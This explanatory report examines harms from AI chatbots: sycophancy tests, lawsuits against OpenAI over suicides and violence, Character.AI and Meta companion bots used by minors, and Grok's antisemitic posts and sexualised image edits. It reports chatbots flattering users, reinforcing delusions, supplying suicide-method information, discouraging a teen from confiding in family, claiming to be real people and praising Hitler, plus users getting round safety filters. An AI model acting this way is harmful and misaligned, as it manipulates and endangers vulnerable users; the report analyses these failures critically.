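*GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the further objection that training against the flattery people can recognise may leave a subtler kind in place, although it argues that reducing obvious flattery is welcome in the short term. HH was easy to catch because it praised a soggy cereal cafe. A model that agreed with its users only slightly too often might please them just as much without producing a reply that anyone would screenshot.

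In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers outside OpenAI tested GPT‑4o and the newer GPT‑5.2, using both normal versions and versions instructed to be more sycophantic, along with other models for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated whole conversations from 1 to 9 for agreement and for flattery. The deliberately sycophantic versions scored higher than every other model, which suggests that the ratings detect sycophancy. The researchers found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

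That is mildly reassuring, since companies have had commercial reasons to make their chatbots more agreeable. But these were secondary measures, and finding no rise is much less reassuring than the sharp fall OpenAI reported. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different conversations and scales. Both also depend on how each test defines sycophancy, and a model used as a judge may be prone to some of the same behavior it is rating.

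Short tests may also miss a chatbot that disagrees politely at first but gives in after an hour. SpiralBench, a test from the summer of 2025, is designed to catch this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains that one language model plays a user and talks to the chatbot for 20 turns, starting from one of 30 prompts on themes such as mania, conspiracy theories and AI consciousness. GPT‑5 then grades each reply on nine criteria, including whether it pushes back, reinforces a delusion or suggests getting help. The test is automated and doesn't depend on a real user becoming unwell, so a company could repeat it before every update.

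OpenAI has also widened its own tests. In October 2025 its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a set of questions on emotional reliance, which its researchers had been studying in April but which was not then part of the launch process. The same month, a team from a Stanford University lab and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, compared GPT‑5 with GPT‑4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT‑5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not recognise harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

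## Suicides, delusions and violence: the lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By December he was writing to it about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether the company had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

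### What the Raines allege

*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) quotes Adam's conversations with GPT‑4o at length. It alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide, and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning. When he wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, ChatGPT offered to help him write them a letter. It sometimes mentioned crisis services but, according to the complaint, continued the conversation when he pressed for more.

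The complaint also reports scores from OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to concern self-harm. The software flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. The Raines say OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone, although ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

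If these figures are right, OpenAI had months of warning in its own data. But the last image Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. That weakens the complaint's claim that the system had "every capability needed" to identify him. Software that scores each message separately can miss the most dangerous one. A count of flagged messages over several weeks would have identified Adam long before April.

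The Raines also blame OpenAI's Model Spec. They say it required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume users had good intentions and not to ask about them. They argue that the hurried launch left no time to resolve this conflict. The conflict could well have mattered, but OpenAI can revise the Model Spec at any time, and it had eleven months to do so between GPT‑4o's launch and Adam's death.

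In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that, before launching GPT‑4o, OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide. If they can prove that, haste becomes a less important explanation, because the company would have known what it was removing.

The complaint cites as evidence OpenAI's admission that GPT‑4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the late-April update, which it released two weeks after Adam died. He could have used the late-March version, which was also sycophantic, but most of the conversations in the complaint took place before that version was released.

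### OpenAI's defence

In a court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

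Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also argued that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI said he had tried to get around the safeguards, and that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI says that the family quoted selected excerpts from the conversations, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal, The Decoder reported. So outsiders cannot judge what the conversations show as a whole. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company promised to make its case with respect for the people involved.

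Still, many of the two sides' claims are compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended help a hundred times and given dangerous answers in between. The parties also don't seem to dispute that Adam was already vulnerable, since the complaint quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI treats that history as the cause of his death, while his parents say that a chatbot built to agree with its users is especially dangerous to someone with that history.

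The misuse argument is harder to accept in full. Under the California test that the Raines rely on, a product must be reasonably safe in uses the maker could foresee, even if it didn't intend them. OpenAI had built self-harm detection into its moderation software, so it evidently expected some users to write about suicide. Its claim that Adam deliberately evaded safeguards is stronger, but a court would have to consider how much effort that took.

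### The cases that followed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Seven more users or families sue in California |
| December 2025 | Two estates sue over a murder and suicide in Connecticut |
| 3 February 2026 | A San Francisco judge coordinates 12 cases |
| May 2026 | A widow sues over the Florida State University shooting |
| June 2026 | Florida sues; so does Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother, over her daughter's suicide |
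| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states and four private plaintiffs sue |
| 17 November 2026 | Oregon sues |

Four of the November 2025 suits concern suicides. The other three come from people who say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards help.

Lawyers asked the court to coordinate these suits with *Raine*, for a total of eight cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the five people who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of the suits rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. The law they cite makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Proving deliberateness will be difficult, because the plaintiffs must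 connect a chatbot's replies with the intentions of the people who built it.

Coordinated proceeding 5431 puts the cases before one judge, but each keeps its own plaintiffs and facts. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank representing a murdered woman's estate opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over, which probably slowed *Raine*, the oldest of them. His order did not address whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. OpenAI later reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases.

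Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The suits allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit brought for Soelberg's estate because his family was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that a design could contribute to a killing without contributing to a suicide, or the reverse. This ruling too was procedural. Adams's estate has one advantage over the Raines, because OpenAI cannot argue that she misused ChatGPT herself.

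The dispute in the mass-shooting cases is over what OpenAI knew. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise a threat in the accused gunman's messages. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That defence is less convincing for the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided that the account showed no credible or imminent plan. In November 2026 OpenAI argued that a court should not hold it to the standard for psychotherapists, who must report a patient's credible threats (Field,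 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). More testing before launch would not have changed the leaders' decision, because the software had already flagged the account to people.

Some of the newer allegations have little evidence to support them so far. James Gates, one of the October 2026 plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, Hindustan Times reported.

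*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that states filed in October. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, though each state filed in its own courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of hurrying from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Oregon's attorney general, who is seeking $2 billion, likewise accuses the company of lying to parents (Konnath, 2026).

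A state that sues over misleading claims generally has to prove that the company deceived consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so the states may avoid the hardest question in the families' cases. But a ruling that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety would be little help in estimating how many people the chatbot had harmed.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

American law usually makes the seller of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was. This rule, called strict liability, does not normally cover services, so a patient suing a doctor has to prove carelessness. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the California cases as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October 2026 it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, arguing that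 ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one. Field (2026) reported that OpenAI also denied liability for criminals' use of factual information.

The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI, like a manufacturer, designs ChatGPT once and sells the same thing to millions of people. A therapist's advice varies because the therapist uses judgment with each patient. ChatGPT's answers vary too, but they come from one model with one set of instructions, so a fault in either can affect every user.

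Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided in the best-known earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over another company's chatbot. National Law Review says the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says it remained open whether the chatbot was a product. The case settled before trial, so it gives those suing OpenAI limited help.

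Whether ChatGPT is a product would not by itself decide *Raine*, although National Law Review calls the question potentially "dispositive" (decisive) in these cases. If a court ruled that ChatGPT was a service, the parents would lose their strict-liability claims. But they also accuse OpenAI of negligence and unfair business practices, so they could still try to prove that the company was careless.

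If ChatGPT is a product, California has two tests for a design defect. A design is defective under the first test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that no parent expects a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with a child. A design is defective under the second test if its risks outweigh its benefits, and a court will consider whether a safer design was practical.

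The Raines propose, as a safer design, the hard stop that ChatGPT already used for copyrighted text. The comparison shows that OpenAI could make the model refuse firmly, but ending the conversation could leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, whereas a person who is refused song lyrics loses very little. A better design would refuse information about suicide methods, keep offering help and bring in a person when warning signs accumulate.

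OpenAI may also have defences under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In June 2026 a California judge rejected both defences in a case that Meta and YouTube had lost over harm to a young user. The judge accepted that the apps' design could be harmful regardless of the posts they contained, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

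Section 230 fits a chatbot poorly, because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. But the distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social network, whose endless feed is separate from the posts in it. ChatGPT's memory might count as design in the same way, but much of the harm the Raines describe came from the chatbot's words, which are both the content and the result of the design.

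### How a hurried launch could show negligence

Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, so a plaintiff does not have to show that the company rushed. In a negligence claim, rushing can be evidence that the company did not take reasonable care. But the plaintiff must still show that proper testing would have found the fault, and that fixing it would probably have prevented the injury.

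The one-week tests of GPT‑4o give the Raines some evidence of haste, but those tests covered catastrophic risks, not teenagers in distress. Their complaint, like the Carrier complaint, alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Proving this would also support their request for punitive damages, for which they must show that the company consciously disregarded people's safety.

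The plaintiffs have a better argument about which tests OpenAI ran. According to *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, GPT‑4o scored 100% on questions about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. In results for longer conversations, which OpenAI published in August 2025, the model scored 73.5%. The questions may also have been harder, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. But the model still failed more than a quarter of the longer tests, and people in distress do not normally stop after one question.

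OpenAI had reason to test GPT‑4o in long conversations before launching it. Microsoft had said publicly in February 2023 that long conversations could confuse Bing's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Writing and running a first set of tests would probably have taken weeks at most. Delaying the launch would have helped if OpenAI had used the time to run them, but it could also have run them at any point in the eleven months after the launch.

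The last step, causation, is the most difficult to prove. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which does not require them to rule out illness or other contributing causes. OpenAI says he found information elsewhere, and could argue that he would have died even if the chatbot had refused every dangerous request. A jury would have to weigh the full transcripts, his medical history and the testimony of people who knew him.

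### What OpenAI's estimates can tell us

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of its users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table converts these shares into numbers of people. Its second and third rows assume that the shares stayed the same as ChatGPT grew, which nobody has shown.

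| Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 900 million (February 2026) | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. If the method wrongly counted one ordinary user in a thousand, it would add about 800,000 people to the first row. The method would also miss people who did not write openly about their thoughts.

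Even an exact count would measure only how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, not how many are in crisis because of it. Suppose the chatbot had no effect on suicide, and its 800 million users died by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year. About 72,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, and many would have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand because they used it every week.

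Those numbers do not show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it changed the rate by just 1% in either direction, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and a list of individual tragedies would not reveal the change. Court cases are also a one-sided sample, because someone who sought help after ChatGPT suggested it has no reason to sue.

Researchers have found reasons to think chatbots can cause harm, but have not measured its extent. Stanford University researchers reported in 2025 that chatbots sometimes answered people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis in ways that could make a crisis worse. OpenAI's month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could not show whether heavy use made people unwell or being unwell led people to use the chatbot more. Both can happen at once when a person who is becoming delusional talks to the chatbot for longer and its agreement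 strengthens the delusion.

OpenAI could learn more from an A/B test with randomly chosen users. If 1% of 800 million users got the new version, about 12,000 of them would normally show signs of suicidal planning in a week. A version that raised the number by a tenth would add 1,200 cases, more than ten times the usual random variation. Errors in detecting these signs would matter less, because they would affect both groups. The test still would not measure deaths, and some of the increase might come from people confiding more in a friendlier model. But such an increase would give the company a reason to stop a rollout.

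### Safeguards since 2025

OpenAI announced changes in late August 2025, around the time the Raines sued and more than four months after Adam's death. It said it would give parents a way to oversee their children's use and make GPT‑5 offer crisis resources more readily. It had launched parental controls by November. Hindustan Times reports that parents can now receive an alert if a child discusses self-harm or suicide, and that OpenAI set up an expert advisory council. The company also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" during long conversations.

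OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but at least one later death has led to a suit. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and led him over three months from Stoic philosophy to darker ideas about life and death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. If this one family's claims are accurate, the problem continued after GPT‑4o was retired and the first round of safeguards was introduced.

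Alerts are difficult to get right because most users are not in crisis. Suppose a detector catches 99% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If OpenAI's estimate is right, 1,500 in a million users would show such signs. The detector would correctly flag 1,485 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 other users, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

OpenAI can have ChatGPT show a crisis line number even on weak evidence, because a false alarm does little harm. Mistakenly messaging a parent or sending the police can do real damage, especially to a teenager who is unsafe at home. Before taking those steps, the company needs stronger evidence, such as repeated flags over several weeks, and a trained person to read the conversation.

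## Character.AI and Meta: companion chatbots used by minors

Character.AI offered companionship from the start. Its users talk to "Characters", chatbots that play a fictional figure, a celebrity or someone the user has made up. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, and OpenAI can argue that it never meant to build a teenager's closest confidant, but Character.AI would find that argument harder to make.

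Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the two developers who left Google after it held back LaMDA over safety and fairness concerns, founded Character Technologies in November 2021. They opened a test version of Character.AI to the public on 16 September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT was released.

### Why a friend seemed easier to release than a doctor

In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), Shazeer told Sarah Wang of a16z, an investor in the company, that a medical chatbot would be slow to launch because its maker would have to be very careful about false information. "But friends you can do really fast," he said. He saw a friend as entertainment, so making things up was "a feature". He wanted to push ahead at once, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

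He was right that an invented fact does less damage in a fantasy story than in a diagnosis, but hallucination is only one of the risks. A chatbot can flatter a lonely person, or become the only one they talk to, without stating anything false. People also used their Characters for more than entertainment. In a transcript published by CEO Interviews, Shazeer says users reported that a video game character had become their therapist. a16z's *Investing in Character.AI* (2023) presented emotional support as one of the product's attractions and suggested that it might relieve loneliness.

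According to *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, internal research at the competing companion app Replika had already shown that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or divorce. Replika's executives considered turning it into a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, worried that "people on the edge" might harm themselves, but such people were using the app anyway.

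Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies over her son's death, told a Senate subcommittee that Shazeer had founded the company to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can", quoting a podcast from April 2023 (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She also said he had bragged that the product would "replace your mom", though Fortune (2023) quotes him introducing that line as a joke.

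In court, Shazeer denied that safety concerns or Google's policies had anything to do with his leaving. Garcia's lawyers say he left to escape them. He told Wang that large companies had "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun. A chatbot usually embarrasses its maker by producing something false or harmful, so brand risk overlaps with danger to users, though the two are not the same. His explanation is therefore closer to the lawyers' than his denial suggests.

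### Sewell Setzer's conversations

Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's son, began using Character.AI in Florida in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Character. His therapist did not know about the chatbot and blamed social media.

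The complaint attributes his attachment partly to how the company designed its Characters. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm", and showed the moving dots that messaging apps display while someone types. Many insisted they were real people when users asked. Claypool reports that the company advertised "AI that feels alive". The complaint also lists things the app lacked, including age checks, a way to report problems, and a setting to exclude indecent content.

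Sewell's parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later, he found it and wrote to the Daenerys Character that he could "come home" to her. The chatbot encouraged him to. He died by suicide moments later.

Neither of those messages mentions suicide, so, as in Adam Raine's case, a filter that scored each one separately could have missed the danger. The model may also have lacked the earlier conversations needed to understand them. Shazeer told Wang in September 2023 that the model could take in only a few thousand tokens, or about the last half hour of conversation. If that was still true in February, the company would have needed separate software that tracked a user over weeks to spot the danger. Garcia says the company had no means of alerting an adult.

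### What the judge decided

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Google had rehired both founders that August as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology. Character.AI responded that it cared deeply about users' safety, according to the Free Speech Center. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because users had a right to receive the Characters' words. They also argued that the app was a service, not a product.

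Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead on 21 May 2025, in an order that Garcia attached to her testimony. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared Characters with figures in video games and with people on social media, both of which have received First Amendment protection. Conway asked how they were alike, since speech has to express something.

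Conway drew on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a social network writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a choice made by people. If the owners instead tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any person has chosen which views to exclude. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

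*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". FIRE has a point, since the company's designers and the users who write Characters' descriptions make choices about what a Character will express. But Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, finding only that the defendants had not yet persuaded her that it was.

On the other dispute, she treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as the missing age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction helps explain why lawyers disagree about what she decided. Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and related suits on undisclosed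 terms.

### How long the safeguards took

| Date | Event | Months after public launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public | 0 |
| By about September 2023 | Software cuts off sexual conversations | Within 12 |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | 17 |
| August 2024 | The app's rating for ages 12 and over ends | 23 |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | 25 |
| December 2024 | The company adds a separate model for under-18s, more filters and a notice after an hour's use | 27 |
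| 25 November 2025 | The company ends open-ended chat for under-18s | 38 |

The company tackled sexual content first. Time's *Noam Shazeer* describes staff "playing whack-a-mole" with sexual conversations, while 123,000 people signed a petition to remove the filters. Garcia's complaint nonetheless quotes sexual exchanges between Sewell and a Character. More work on the filters before launch might have prevented some of these, because the company was trying to stop such conversations.

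The measures aimed at minors came much later, though some, such as changing an age rating or showing a notice after an hour, take little engineering. Training a separate model takes longer, but the company could have kept minors out in the meantime. It had reason to know they were using the app, which carried a 12+ rating, and Fortune had reported in July 2023 that the user base "skews young".

Excluding minors had a commercial cost, and it works only if the company can identify them. Even the milder changes of December 2024 drew complaints that Characters had become too restrictive and lacked personality. In October 2026 the company, which investors had valued at about $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell assets to Disney for $20 million. In its filing, the company blamed high costs, possible liability in lawsuits and dealings with regulators, so the ban on minors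 was at most one cause among several.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

Meta released companion chatbots in early 2024 on social networks that teenagers already used. Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about AI chatbots in September 2023 (*Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*). Unlike a start-up, Meta had a large safety staff.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a rule that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited describing sexual actions to a child in roleplay. Another rule let a chatbot praise a child's attractiveness, with an example addressed to an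 eight-year-old.

The document stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

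These were the standards for judging the chatbots' replies, so a tester who followed them would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child, however long the testing lasted. That is true even if reviewers missed a few bad examples because the document was so long.

Documents from a New Mexico lawsuit show that some staff objected early. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, quotes Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, who wrote in January 2024 that offering adults romantic chatbots that played minors was not "advisable or defensible". According to the summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". In March one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.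 Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, also thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic ones. His correction is fair, and the filing contains no message that Zuckerberg wrote himself. But the correction doesn't address the allegation about parental controls.

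The messages quoted from the filing are about how strict the rules should be, and none mentions a shortage of time. Evidence that Meta wanted engaging chatbots comes from press reports. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Zuckerberg had told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible.

Within weeks of the rules becoming public, Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, saying it was preparing a new version for them. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) noted that this coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial. In April, two years after employees described Zuckerberg refusing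 parental controls, Meta said it would let parents see the topics their children discussed with its AI.

New Mexico won a $375 million verdict in March 2026. The state's case was mainly about sexual abuse, trafficking and recommendation algorithms that connected adults with teenagers, so the verdict is weak evidence about harm from chatbots.

### Whether more time would have helped

Companies could have tested how a companion responds to someone in distress, as outside researchers did in *Chatbots and Mental Health*, by De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues. (This is Julian De Freitas, not Character.AI's co-founder.) They found signs of mental health crises in a "non-negligible minority" of real conversations from two companion apps. They also tested several commercial apps extensively and found that the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it appropriately. In an experiment,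 consumers reacted negatively to risky and unhelpful replies.

The second study is the most useful because a company could run the same kind of test before launch. The experiment suggests that companies also have a commercial reason to fix bad replies. But users may not object to harmful affection, just as many did not object to ChatGPT's flattery. Sewell paid for a subscription to the service that his mother blames for his death, and a company looking at his use would have concluded that he was satisfied.

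Companions do seem to help some people. Claypool cites a survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, in which 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. He also cites a Harvard Business School study in which 15-minute conversations with a companion over a week relieved adults' loneliness better than watching YouTube did. The first result is self-reported, and we can't infer much from either about a 14-year-old who talks to a Character every day for ten months. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers, which Claypool also cites, over half used AI companions at least a few times a month.

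Character.AI struggled to block sexual content partly for lack of time, because it was trying to build filters while users tried to get round them. But the company wanted users to become attached, forming a relationship with a Character and returning to it, and Wang mentioned an average of two hours' use a day as a sign of success. A longer trial judged by daily use would have encouraged the company to launch, as OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update did.

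Dependence also develops over months, so even a company looking for it could miss it in a short trial. Character.AI could have opened to adults first and studied its heaviest users for a year before deciding whether to admit teenagers. Some adults would still have been at risk, but Sewell would have been too young to join.

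## Grok: antisemitic posts and sexualised images

The two notorious failures of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, became obvious within days, unlike a teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. Both followed changes to the product around the model, which a company can make without launching a new model.

Grok also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when anyone mentions its account under a post. Everyone reading the thread can see a hateful reply from Grok, whereas one from ChatGPT normally reaches a single user.

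### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the same holiday weekend xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that another update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler".

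xAI apologised late on Friday. It blamed "deprecated code" (old code that developers no longer intend to use), which had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) placed this code "upstream" of the chatbot and said it was independent of the language model. The update was active for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

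"Upstream" refers to the software that assembles the text a model receives, including its instructions and the thread it is answering. xAI said the old code had added instructions to match the tone of a post and not to worry about causing offence. In an antisemitic thread, a model that follows those instructions will write more antisemitic posts. Grok could pick up a thread's tone in a single reply, whereas Bing's chatbot drifted over long conversations.

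Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The timing favours xAI's account, since the worst posts began after the update and xAI stopped them by removing the code. But the model's training could also have mattered, because a model trained differently might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions. The weekend's instruction about political incorrectness may also have contributed, much as several changes combined to make GPT‑4o flatter its users.

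xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, to stop staff from changing them without review and to have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication let outsiders read the July instruction, but the promised review did not stop the update less than two months later.

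Staff could have tested the update properly in an afternoon by collecting a few hundred real threads, including hateful ones, and comparing Grok's replies before and after the change. xAI could also have used the new code for only 1% of replies at first. Changes to instructions normally reach every user at once because they are easy to make, but a company can release them in stages.

A change to a chatbot's instructions is also easy to undo. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back its flattering update, but restoring old instructions can take minutes. xAI therefore probably spent most of the 16 hours that Grok's update was active noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The update had gone live late at night in California, where xAI is based.

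xAI launched its new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts. Its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later, or about twice as long as Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders had good reason to want that report sooner, but it would not have prevented the July failure. A model card describes tests of a model, and xAI had changed the text that it fed to an existing one.

### A button for editing other people's photographs

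Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X. Complaints of abuse followed, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Some users had Grok partly or fully undress people in pictures without those people's consent. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and that X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. The victims included children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users had Grok put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically harmed.

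The published estimates differ partly because they count different things.

| What the estimate covers | Period | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of women | Nine days | At least 1.8 million |
| Sexualised images of anyone | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 29 December to 8 January | About 23,000 |

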